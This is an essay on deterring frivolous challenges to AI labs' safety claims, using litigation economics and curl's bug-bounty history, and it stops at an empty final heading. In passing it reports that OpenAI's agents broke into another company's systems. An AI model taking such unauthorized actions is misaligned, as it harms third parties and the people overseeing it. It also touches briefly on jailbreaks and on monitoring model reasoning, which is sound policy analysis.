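# Deterring frivolous challenges to AI labs' safety claims without silencing valid ones

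## Who contests AI labs' safety claims, and what it costs them

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish *safety claims*, which are statements that a model is safe enough, that a risk is below a threshold, or that the lab followed its own safety rules. Governments, customers and the public rely on the claims because few of them can test a model themselves. Academic researchers, watchdog groups, security testers hoping for a reward and, lately, state prosecutors dispute these claims. A *challenge* is any outside submission that disputes a safety claim, whether it is a flaw report, a published test, a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit.

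Some challenges are right. Others are honest mistakes, spam or attacks, and somebody has to spend time reading them. A fee, a fine, a ban or the threat of a suit can discourage bad challenges, but it also scares off some good ones, because people deciding whether to file rarely know for certain how a reviewer will rule. This loss of good challenges is the *chilling effect*, and the design problem is to keep out junk without losing too many valid warnings.

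### What labs claim, and what outsiders cannot check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements, which report a score, from normative ones, which use the score to argue that a model is fit for release, stays under a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. A 94% refusal rate on a public test is a score, but it becomes a safety claim once the lab offers it as grounds for release.

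One type of safety claim is that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the lab's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied on public and private tests, including an internal set of 20 recent flaws in a browser component, and on expert-led attacks against a hardened browser and operating system. Someone who thinks the rating is too high or too low would need the private tests, the software that surrounded the model during them, and the same access to the model, because the charted results came from a special-access configuration rather than the one ordinary customers use.

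A lab may also claim that a model has *not* crossed a threshold. In the *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of "CB-2", the level at which it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back new chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence is expert opinion. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. The experts generally worked with an earlier version, unavailable to the public, that was trained without the usual refusals. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that labs almost never publish the protocol behind such exercises or the reasoning behind the threshold. Anthropic did publish its scoring scale, but not the conversations that the experts scored.

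In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably stays under CB-2. They objected that this conclusion relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, and they saw no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check this particular risk. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's abilities, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources, but they could not settle this from the published information alone.

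Outsiders can more easily gather evidence about claims that a safeguard is adequate. OpenAI wrote that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get past safeguards), against 59% for an earlier model. The announcement did not include the prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that claims about how well a model resists such attacks usually omit the jailbreak set and the grading rules. Still, anyone with an account can attack the released model, and a working jailbreak is evidence that others can verify. It is limited evidence against OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI never said the safeguards always hold. Refuting "sufficiently" would require knowing how often attacks succeed, what the lab's monitoring catches afterwards and how much remaining risk the lab accepts.

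Labs also make claims of compliance. Many have a *safety framework*, a published document that describes how the lab tests for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish one and follow it. After a watchdog group alleged a breach, OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with such laws (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Vishwarupe and colleagues do not list this type separately because they focus on scientific papers. An outsider needs no laboratory to compare the framework's wording with that of the release documents, but cannot read the internal deliberations on which the company relies.

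Vishwarupe and colleagues rate several types of claim and see an "evidential inversion," in which the more consequential a claim is, the less of it outsiders can reproduce. Researchers who report a standard image-recognition result release their code, model and test set, while a lab typically summarizes a weapons exercise in a few paragraphs. The ratings are the judgment of people arguing for new conference rules, not a count of claims, though the Anthropic and OpenAI documents fit the pattern reasonably well. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full set of bioweapons test questions could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders would therefore have only partial evidence even if a lab were perfectly candid, and their challenges would sometimes be wrong.

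### Where a challenge can go

Writing to the lab takes the least time and money. The lab's own staff decide how seriously to take the report, and they don't have to answer unless the lab has promised to, for instance through a *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The lab may not reply at all. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of attempts to draw harmful output from models, describes how researchers asked several companies for permission to test their closed models and got no reply. The researchers weren't disputing a safety claim, but without an answer they did not test those models.

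Anyone can publish a challenge without the lab's or anyone else's consent. Readers judge its merit, and the lab may ignore it. The LessWrong review was published this way, as is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies with an independent review panel. The weakness of such challenges is their evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a lab's test or whether the lab softened a bad result.

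Officials decide what happens to a complaint made to a regulator, and they may do so without telling anyone. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, which treats false or misleading statements as violations and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The law also orders the state's Office of Emergency Services to open a channel through which any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a lab's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. These requirements suit an event, but a researcher who thinks a lab misread its own test results has no incident date to report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's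 *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), so other researchers cannot simply request them and build on them. In Europe, the AI Act includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products.

A lawsuit is the one kind of challenge a lab must answer, because a defendant who ignores a suit can lose by default. A judge or jury decides the case, and the court can order the company to hand over documents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on June 1, named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026), the suit cites cases in which prosecutors allege that people used ChatGPT while planning violent crimes, and OpenAI replied that it had put safety measures in place. Private challengers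 have a harder time, because American courts ordinarily require a plaintiff to have suffered an injury, and private citizens cannot enforce SB 53. Someone who merely believes that a published risk rating is wrong usually has no case.

### The lab as judge of its own claims

Most challenges that reach a decision-maker with access to the evidence are decided by the lab itself, which has a stake in the answer. Upholding a challenge can mean delaying a release, correcting a public document or giving a regulator grounds for a penalty, whereas the lab can reject one with a form letter. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They add that outside assessors do not fully solve the problem, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment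 that uses non-public information.

Labs' stake in their safety claims doesn't prove they are dishonest, and they do publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 system card, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Labs also have a selfish reason to want true reports of flaws, because criminals may soon find the same flaws that researchers do.

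The conflict of interest probably matters most for challenges that are neither clearly valid nor clearly frivolous. A lab would find it hard to deny a working jailbreak and can easily reject gibberish honestly. But if someone argues that three chemists are too few to support a release decision, an employee of the company that wants to release can dismiss the argument as opinion. Few impartial reviewers are available to judge such challenges instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential panel of five to seven unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, who could examine evidence too sensitive to publish. Their pilot would handle at most five conference papers per cycle and would not cover the documents that labs issue at release.

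### Wrong, baseless and malicious are different things

Complaints about "bad" challenges tend to mix up merit and motive. A *valid challenge* is one that a competent, impartial reviewer would uphold. An *honest mistake* has a reasonable basis but turns out to be wrong. A *frivolous challenge* has no reasonable basis in fact or rule, whatever the challenger's motive. A *bad-faith challenge* is intended to harass, extort, advertise or gain an edge, and it may have an excellent basis.

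A security firm that wants a lab's business might find a prompt that makes a model write attack code the lab said it had blocked. It might then threaten to publish the finding on the morning of a product launch unless the lab signs a consulting contract. This is extortion, but the prompt still works, and a lab that dismisses the report because of who sent it leaves the vulnerability unfixed.

Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot whether its maker is hiding the chatbot's ability to design viruses. The chatbot answers yes, and he sends the transcript to the attorney general as a confession. He is sincere, but his complaint is frivolous because chatbots readily produce false statements about themselves, and the transcript is no evidence of anything the lab knew or hid.

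A graduate student reruns a lab's refusal test through its public service, gets 70% where the lab reported 94%, and posts that the lab overstated its result. She is wrong because the lab had tested a different version of the model, but her inference was reasonable given what she could see. The lab caused her error by leaving out the version identifier, one of the items Vishwarupe and colleagues say an outsider needs to evaluate this kind of claim.

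These differences matter to anyone writing a rule against frivolous challenges. A rule that punished everyone who turned out to be wrong would punish the student as well as the teacher. If it punished bad motives instead, the teacher would go unpunished, and the firm would keep its working jailbreak to itself or sell it.

### Who pays for what

Challengers first have to spend time or money on preparation, and the amount varies enormously. A bug hunter may need an evening. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 human participants on one biology task and allowed each of them two to three hours. At the $150 to $250 an hour that the LessWrong reviewers estimated for such specialists, repeating only the human half of that comparison would cost roughly $17,000 to $43,000. Formal challenges can also require filing fees, deposits and lawyers' fees.

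Challengers can also lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes researchers whose account a company repeatedly suspended without warning or justification. Blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard for them to open another. These experiences don't show how common suspensions are, but even rare ones can deter researchers whose other projects run on the same models, because they could lose access for all of that work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes testers to bans or even legal action. This has led to calls for a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who follow stated rules.

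Damage to a challenger's reputation is harder to measure. The field is small, so a researcher's peers are likely to hear about it if an accusation against a lab turns out to be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the pool of qualified reviewers partly overlaps with the labs, so the lab a researcher challenges may be a future employer or collaborator.

A bad challenge burdens people other than the challenger. Someone has to triage each report, reading it to decide whether it deserves investigation, and a fluent, plausible, wrong report takes longer to dismiss than an obvious hoax. While staff read it, valid reports wait. Bommasani and colleagues, discussing public systems for reporting AI harms, call it critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. Public false alarms confuse people about which models are dangerous, and after several, a true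 alarm gets less attention. False alarms can also delay a lab's work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, and a convincing false report of a similar incident could hold up work until engineers ruled it out.

Charging for challenges has some appeal because people who send junk reports do almost no work and take almost no risk. But researchers with valid challenges already have to prepare them and risk a ban, while most of the benefit goes to the model's users and the public.

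## How a fee or a penalty changes who brings a challenge

Suppose someone considering a challenge to a safety claim thinks a reviewer will uphold it with probability p. If the reviewer upholds it, she gains a benefit worth b dollars, such as a bounty, a publication or the satisfaction of getting a dangerous flaw fixed. Preparing the challenge takes c dollars' worth of her time and money, whatever the reviewer decides. Her expected net gain is pb − c, so she files if p is greater than c/b, which is her *filing threshold*.

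Whoever receives challenges can charge for filing them. If a challenger pays a fee f that she never gets back, her expected gain drops to pb − c − f and her threshold rises to (c + f)/b. A *deposit* is money that a challenger pays when filing and gets back if the challenge succeeds. With a deposit of f, she loses the money only if the reviewer rejects her challenge, which happens with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain is pb − c − (1 − p)f. Setting that to zero gives a threshold of (c + f)/(b + f). This is always lower than the threshold under a fee, because successful challengers get their deposits back.

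### The same $100 for two people

The table gives the chance of success above which each of two invented challengers files. One is a bounty hunter who spends $50 worth of time on a report that could earn him $5,000. The other is a careful researcher who spends $900 worth of time on a test that would earn her $1,000 if a reviewer upheld it.

| | No charge | $100 fee | $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
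| Bounty hunter (c = $50, b = $5,000) | 1% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Careful researcher (c = $900, b = $1,000) | 90% | 100%, so she never files | 90.9% |

A fee raises the threshold by f/b, so it most affects people with little to gain. The $100 fee is 2% of the hunter's prize and 10% of the researcher's. If the researcher is 95% sure of her result, she expects to gain $50 when filing is free and lose $50 with the fee. The deposit costs her only $5 on average. A hunter who is wrong 19 times out of 20 and pays the fee every time still makes an average of $100 per report.

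Raising the charge doesn't fix this. To keep the hunter from filing a challenge until he has a 50% chance of winning, the fee would have to be $2,450, which is more than the researcher could ever win. A deposit would have to be $4,900, and the researcher would then need a 98% chance of winning for a challenge to be worthwhile.

Small charges work much better against reports that cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose somebody has a chatbot write reports for $1 each, and each has one chance in a thousand of winning $5,000. He expects to make $4 per report, so he has good reason to send thousands. With a $10 deposit, he expects to lose about $6 per report, while the careful researcher's threshold rises only from 90% to 90.1%. The case for a deposit therefore depends a lot on whether junk reports are mass-produced or written by people who put in an evening's work and hope to get lucky.

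A $100 fee or deposit won't stop someone who profits from the accusation itself. Suppose a rival company spends $500 on a complaint and gets press coverage worth $20,000 however the reviewer rules. Even with no chance of winning, it expects to make $19,500, and the fee or deposit reduces that only to $19,400. A deposit big enough to stop the rival would raise the researcher's threshold for filing to a 99.5% chance of winning. Keeping complaints confidential until someone has read them might remove part of the reward, but the rival could still publish the accusation on its own. The rival's complaint may also be valid, even if its motive is bad.

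### When most of the benefit goes to other people

The b in the formula includes only what the challenger gets. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) points out that a person deciding whether to sue ignores the defendant's legal costs, which tends to produce too many lawsuits. But the benefit to society can be larger or smaller than the plaintiff's gain, so there may also be too few.

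The public benefit of a valid challenge to a safety claim is usually much larger than the challenger's own benefit. Suppose a researcher thinks she has an even chance of being upheld, and that a successful challenge would prevent $1 million of harm to a model's users. The users' expected gain from her filing is $500,000, but she expects to lose $400 even though filing is free, so she stays silent. A fee can only make this worse, and the obvious remedy is to pay her more for being right.

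A bigger reward also attracts more frivolous challenges. *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) shows that raising the reward for winners and the penalty for losers together can prevent this. The paper's threshold for suing is the deposit formula, with the court's award in place of b and the penalty in place of f. In its example, one plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning, another has an 80% chance, and a trial costs each side $20,000. If winners get $100,000 and losers pay no penalty, both sue. If winners get $174,000 and losers pay $46,000, the weak plaintiff no longer gains anything by suing, while the strong one gains more than before. The defendant still expects to pay $75,000, so it has the same reason to avoid causing harm, and expected litigation costs fall by half.

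The same approach works on the two invented challengers. If each stands to gain $5,000 and must deposit $2,000, the bounty hunter's threshold rises from 1% to 29% and the researcher's falls from 90% to 41%. Hers falls only because her reward is larger. The larger reward alone would lower it to 18%, and the deposit raises it from there to 41%. With the same deposit and her original $1,000 reward, her threshold would be about 97%.

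Polinsky and Rubinfeld assume that plaintiffs know their own chances, that they care only about average outcomes, and that nothing limits how large the award and the penalty can be. The first assumption is doubtful for safety claims, because the lab holds much of the evidence a challenger would need to judge whether she is right. The third is false for a researcher who doesn't have $2,000 for a deposit. Somebody also has to fund the larger reward. A lab can do this through a bounty, but a person who complains to a regulator typically gets no money for being right, so nothing would offset a penalty for being wrong.

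### Charging the loser for the winner's lawyers

Courts in much of the world use a *loser-pays rule*, under which the loser pays both sides' legal costs. For a plaintiff, this is like a deposit whose size depends on how much the defendant spends on lawyers, plus a refund of his own costs if he wins. In the United States, each side ordinarily pays its own costs. Under *one-way fee-shifting*, either only the plaintiff or only the defendant can owe the other side's costs.

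Shavell (1981) compared all four in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*. In his example, a trial would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500, and the award would be $10,000. The table uses his formulas to show the chance of winning at which suing becomes worthwhile, both for that claim and for a smaller one of $1,200.

| Who pays the legal costs | $10,000 claim | $1,200 claim |
|---|---|---|
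| Each side pays its own | 10% | 83% |
| Loser pays both sides' | 20% | 68% |
| Only the defendant can owe the other side's costs | 9% | 45% |
| Only the plaintiff can owe the other side's costs | 22% | 93% |

Loser-pays discourages long shots at a big award, as its supporters intend. For the small claim, it lowers the chance of winning at which suing is worthwhile, because a plaintiff who is probably right will probably get his costs back. With these legal bills, a plaintiff prefers loser-pays to covering his own costs if his chance of winning is above 60%. Katz (1998) adds in *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, a survey of this research, that some long shots are worth having, such as suits that test or clarify the law.

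Loser-pays discourages even a careful researcher with a strong case and little at stake, because a lab's lawyers cost far more than hers. If she would spend $900 to win $1,000 and the lab would spend $100,000 defending itself, she needs a 90% chance of winning to break even when each side pays its own costs, and a 99% chance under loser-pays. The lab also has some control over that threshold, because it chooses how much to spend. Katz explains that under loser-pays each side discounts its spending by its chance of winning, since the other side may end up with the bill. A lab that is 90% confident of winning therefore treats a dollar of legal work as if it cost ten cents.

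Risk further discourages people without much money from bringing a challenge. A graduate student can't treat one loss as ordinary business, as a company that fights many cases can. In Shavell's example, where each side pays its own costs, a risk-averse plaintiff with $5,000 needs roughly a 13.5% chance of winning $10,000 before he will sue, while a risk-neutral plaintiff needs 10%. Shavell finds that the effect is strongest under loser-pays, where the gap between winning and losing is widest.

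Shavell's model also assumes that people sue only for money and that a suit costs nothing before trial. But many safety challengers care about being right or about the danger itself, and they do most of their spending before they file. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) partly corrects the second assumption by requiring that a plaintiff's expected settlement exceed his pretrial costs.

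### When it is cheaper to pay than to check

So far a challenger gets b only if a reviewer agrees with him. In court, many plaintiffs collect a settlement without a ruling. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows how a plaintiff can extract money even when the defendant knows the case is too weak for the plaintiff to take to trial. Answering the suit costs the defendant money, so he saves by settling for any smaller amount.

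A defendant who can't tell good cases from bad has a harder problem. *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation* (Katz, 1990) models plaintiffs who know their suits are frivolous and defendants who can't tell. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* (Bone) gives the example of Mary, a shopkeeper whose customer sues her after a fall. People who really slipped on a wet floor win $50,000 in 80% of trials, and a trial costs each side $10,000, so they will settle for $30,000. Someone who tripped over his own shoelaces would never go to trial, but he can pay the $1,000 filing cost and hope Mary makes him the same offer.

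If Mary pays everyone, each suit costs her $30,000. If she refuses everyone, the fakers give up and cost her nothing, but each genuine suit costs her $50,000 on average. The two policies cost the same when 40% of the suits are fake. When fewer are fake, she prefers to pay everyone, which attracts more fakers, and when more are fake, she prefers to refuse, which drives them away. The share of fakes therefore stays around 40%. Mary pays about one time in thirty, just often enough for fakers to break even.

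Doubling the filing cost to $2,000 doesn't change the 40%, because Mary still faces the same choice between paying and refusing. She ends up paying about two times in thirty. This is why Katz predicted that higher filing costs would not deter frivolous suits, contrary to the simple threshold model, in which a higher fee always deters someone. Katz also argued that a loser-pays rule does little against frivolous suits that nobody can identify without a trial, because the faker drops the suit before anyone loses.

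Settlement also weakens the case for loser-pays. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Does the English Rule Discourage Low-Probability-of-Prevailing Plaintiffs?*, found that when they allowed for settlement, loser-pays sent more weak plaintiffs to trial than the American rule did. The usual result, that loser-pays keeps weak plaintiffs away, came from models in which every suit went to trial. Katz's survey explains that loser-pays widens the gap between the settlements that plaintiffs with good and bad evidence would accept. Both sides then bargain harder, fewer cases settle, and the additional cases that reach trial are weaker than the ones that would have gone to trial anyway.

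The settlement models don't fit most safety challenges, because a lab can't pay to suppress a test that someone has already published and ordinarily can't pay someone to withdraw a complaint to a regulator. They fit better where a lab might pay to end a dispute, for example when a security firm threatens to spoil a product launch unless it gets a consulting contract, or when a bounty program hands out small awards to avoid arguments. A program that verifies every flaw before paying leaves fakers with nothing to collect, but it has to check every report.

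### Penalties for the worst challenges only

A deposit takes money from everyone who loses, including people who made honest mistakes. A *sanction* is a penalty that applies only after a filing is found to be frivolous or in bad faith, so it affects honest mistakes only when reviewers misjudge them. Reviewers do make errors. If they judge a valid challenge frivolous with probability e, the challenger faces an expected penalty of e times S, where S is the size of the sanction.

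The researcher has a 95% chance of success and a bounty hunter has a 2% chance. Without a sanction, each expects to make $50. If reviewers recognize the hunter's report as frivolous half the time and mistake the researcher's for frivolous 1% of the time, any sanction above $100 makes the hunter's report unprofitable. The researcher keeps filing as long as the sanction is below $5,000. If reviewers called every rejected challenge frivolous, her risk of being sanctioned would be 5%, and she would keep filing only if the sanction were below $1,000. The sanction would then work like a deposit for her, except that she would pay it after the rejection instead of before filing.

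The risk of a ban can also deter valid challenges, even when there is no fine. If the researcher has other projects worth $50,000 that depend on access to a lab's models, a 1% risk of losing her account costs her $500 on average, ten times what she expected to make from the challenge. Labs that want valid challenges should probably worry more about the risk of a ban than about the size of a filing fee.

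A reviewer could decide which losers to penalize by how badly they lost. *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (Bebchuk and Chang, 1994) studies such rules for lawsuits. In their model, a plaintiff knows how strong his case is, but the court sees its strength with some random error, so weak cases sometimes win and strong ones sometimes lose. They proved that no rule based only on who won can be relied on to keep out all the undeserving suits and let in all the deserving ones.

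Suppose a claim is worth $3,000, the plaintiff's costs are $1,000, the defendant's are $1,500, and an exactly borderline case wins half the time. Ideally, a plaintiff with a borderline case would just break even by suing. If each side pays its own costs, he expects to make $500, so people with worse cases sue as well. If the loser pays both sides' costs, he still expects to make $250. If he has to pay the defendant's costs whenever he loses, and can never recover his own, he expects to lose $250, and some people with deserving cases don't sue. The court can make him break even by charging him the defendant's costs only when he loses badly, and defining "badly" so that a borderline case has a one in three chance of losing that way. Then only people with better than borderline cases expect to gain by suing.

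Bebchuk and Chang point out that legal costs can be too small to deter the borderline plaintiff. With $10,000 at stake, he expects to win $5,000, which is more than both sides' legal costs together, so he would sue even if he always had to pay them. To deter him, the court would have to add a fine.

For safety claims I would expect the information the rule needs to be a bigger obstacle.

The court has to know how large its errors tend to be, but reviewers of safety claims have few past rulings to learn from. Their errors are also unlikely to be random. A correct warning about a kind of failure that nobody has seen before may look hopeless to a reviewer, so its author could "lose badly." Bebchuk and Chang also call a suit frivolous if the plaintiff thinks it doesn't deserve to win, a definition that covers many challenges with a reasonable basis. They allow for this by letting a court set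 a lower bar for suits with public value, such as those that rely on new legal theories.

Their plaintiff has a good idea of how strong his own case is. Bone models the opposite situation, in which the defendant knows the truth and the plaintiff can find out only by paying for an investigation. Plaintiffs in his model sometimes file without investigating, even when the cost is moderate, and he proposes a way to judge a suit frivolous because the plaintiff failed to investigate. That test is sensible for someone who never ran the prompt he complains about, but it would be unfair to a researcher who needed a lab's private test results, because she couldn't have bought them.

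### Whether a report is worth reading

The person who receives challenges also has a threshold for triaging them. Let v be the share of challenges that are valid, t the cost of triaging one, and L the loss from missing a valid one. Triaging a challenge prevents an average loss of vL, so it is worthwhile when vL is greater than t. If triage costs $100 and a missed flaw costs $10,000, more than 1% of challenges must be valid. If a missed flaw could cost $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. This gives junk senders a reason to allege catastrophes, so the recipient can't simply take the alleged harm as L.

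A program can estimate v from its *confirmed rate*, the share of submitted reports that are real problems of the kind it covers, as the open-source project curl does. But a charge can raise the confirmed rate and still do harm. Suppose 100 reports arrive and five are valid. As before, each report costs $100 to triage and a valid one is worth $10,000. If a fee drives away 80 junk reports and one valid one, the valid share rises from 5% to 21% and the reader saves $8,100 in triage, but losing the valid report costs $10,000. With these numbers, a charge does more good than harm only if it removes more than 99 junk reports for every valid one.

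The answer changes if the staff can't read every report. Suppose they have time for only 20 and can't tell in advance which are valid. Without the fee, they read 20 of the 100 reports and find one valid report on average. With the fee, they read all 19 that arrive and find four. A fee is therefore easier to defend for a small team that already has more reports than it can read than for a company that could afford to hire more readers.

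L is also different for the public than for a lab. The public's L includes the harm that a flaw would do to users and bystanders, while a lab counts only the harm to itself, minus what it would lose by admitting the mistake. If upholding a challenge means postponing a profitable release, the lab's L can fall below zero, and then the lab gains nothing by reading even a report that is certain to be right.

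## Paying for reports with no penalty for bad ones: curl and Google

curl is a free program that moves data over the internet, and most phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain a copy. From April 2019 to January 2026 its maintainers ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. The bounty offered $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Filing was free, and a wrong report cost its author only the time it took to write.

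In both a bug report and a challenge to a safety claim, an outsider tells an organization that its product is less safe than it believes, and the organization's own people decide whether the outsider is right. Bug reports are easier to judge because a security team can usually run the code and see whether the flaw is there. curl also publishes most of the reports it rejects, so outsiders can check its decisions.

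### From seven reports per flaw to twenty

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program had turned up 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers over $100,000 by the time it ended, or roughly $1,150 per flaw. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of reports were confirmed, so the team read about seven for each real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and the team had to read at least 20.

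Even in the good years, most reports were wrong. Of the first 415, the team confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and judged that another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg found them as easy to discard as crude spam. Later invalid reports took much longer to dismiss. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a May 2025 report that came with a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake.

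According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), three or four members of the seven-person security team looked at each report, and each of them spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. Even at 30 minutes per person, the team spent 10 to 14 hours reading per real flaw at the old rate and 30 to 40 hours at the new one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg blamed much of this on "AI slop", junk that people generate with a chatbot and send without checking. But he classed only about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 as slop, while about 95% were not real vulnerabilities. Filtering out all the slop would have left about 80 of every 100 reports, five of them real, so the team would still have read about 16 reports for each real one. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, in ways that were harder to spot.

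### Bans, ridicule and a fee that curl refused to charge

curl's maintainers added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had. Bans did little because anyone could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowered a reporter's reputation score when curl rejected a report, but this mattered only a little to professionals with a record to protect and hardly at all to newcomers.

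Public ridicule deterred some frivolous reports, but many still came, and curl kept ridicule as a policy. Stenberg thought many of the people he mocked sincerely believed they were helping, so their reports were frivolous but not in bad faith. A beginner who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it has reason to fear the same treatment. We can't tell from curl's figures how many such people stayed silent.

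People kept suggesting that curl charge a fee and refund it for proper reports. Stenberg agreed that this would probably reduce the junk significantly, which fits the filing-threshold model, in which small deposits work best against reports that take almost no effort to produce. He still refused, because a fee seemed hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. Handling international payments, refunds and disputes would make more work for the people the fee was supposed to relieve. He also expected a fee to deter some people who had found real problems. He didn't rule out charging one later.

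Instead, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg had accepted that this might drive away some skilled professionals, but he believed the best reporters would still come forward. He also doubted that money was reporters' only motive. In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said people want credit on their résumés for a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Reporters could still get that credit, at no charge, after the payments ended.

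### Little junk, too many good reports

On February 4, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Later that month, the number of reports had fallen substantially, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). But when curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and some junk senders might not have found the new address yet. GitHub worked poorly for the team, partly because they couldn't publish rejected reports there, so they returned to HackerOne on March 1 without restoring the reward.

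*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late April the share of curl's reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, on about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost every reporter now used AI, but the junk had not returned and most of the reports were very good. Soon curl was receiving more than one report a day, or about one real vulnerability a week at that confirmed rate. In mid-2025, when it received two reports a week and one in twenty was real, it had been getting one real vulnerability about every ten weeks.

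In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed from all sources in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Hardly any were severe, but the team has to reproduce and fix each one, work out when it entered the code and write a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. A refundable fee would have done little to reduce this work, because people who sent valid reports would have got their money back.

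So the maintainers closed the channel for July 2026. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, and the team rested and caught up on other work. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from the closure. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, which in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours. If she had found it in early July, she would have had to wait until August to report it.

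Since October 26, curl has required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them, Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Only reports of flaws in the two most serious grades stay private. Over 90% of past submissions would have fallen in the public group. Attackers can now see minor flaws before users have a fix, a risk that Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable.

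The maintainers also raised the bar for what counts as a vulnerability, but they can't dismiss every minor flaw, because a reporter can appeal. Stenberg describes one reporter who took a rejected report to MITRE, the organization that settles disputes over CVEs. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, got much the same answer each time, and ruled for curl on June 24. The appeal took more than four months, but it gave the reporter a decision from someone other than the maintainers. Outsiders who dispute a lab's safety claim usually have no such independent body to appeal to.

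The stricter bar affects the most recent figures. Curl had signed up for Anthropic's automated scanner, which sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, and the curl team confirmed five of them.

| Reports to curl | Reward offered | Confirmed rate | Reports per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 415 reports, to about the end of 2023 | Yes | 15% | 6 or 7 |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% | More than 20 |
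| Spring 2026 | No | 15–16% | 6 or 7 |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | No | 11% | 9 |

By this measure, the spring 2026 reports were only as good as those from before the flood, but this understates the improvement. Of the 45 findings in Anthropic's scan, 36 were real bugs that posed no security risk, and four were worthless. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, about 43% described such bugs. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of those reports identified something worth fixing, compared with about a third of the first 415. A confirmed rate depends on what the recipient chooses to count, and curl had just changed its standard. A lab could raise or lower its own rate in the same way, for instance by classifying a true report of a misleading test as "not a safety issue".

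### Did ending the reward help?

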